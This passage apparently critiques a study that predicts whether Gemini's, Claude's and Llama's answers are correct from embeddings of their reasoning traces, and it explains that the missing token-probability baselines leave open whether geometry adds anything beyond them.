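The researchers had only the text of Gemini's and Claude's answers, so they couldn't compute log-probability, next-token entropy, predictive entropy or the version of semantic entropy that uses probabilities. Geometry may still be useful to people who also have only the text, because embedding the traces costs about $0.00003 per question once a model has written them. But the results can't show whether geometry improves predictions that already use token probabilities.

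Other baselines, such as trace length and semantic entropy, can be computed from text alone. Neither combined predictor includes trace length, and the researchers tested semantic entropy only in a pilot with Gemini on MedQA, where it scored 0.590. Llama's weights are public, so anyone who runs the model can record its token probabilities. A stronger test would fit a baseline predictor to Llama's answers using log-probability, semantic entropy, option-matched agreement, length and stated confidence, then add only the embedding measures. It would also base the correctness label on the model's own answer.
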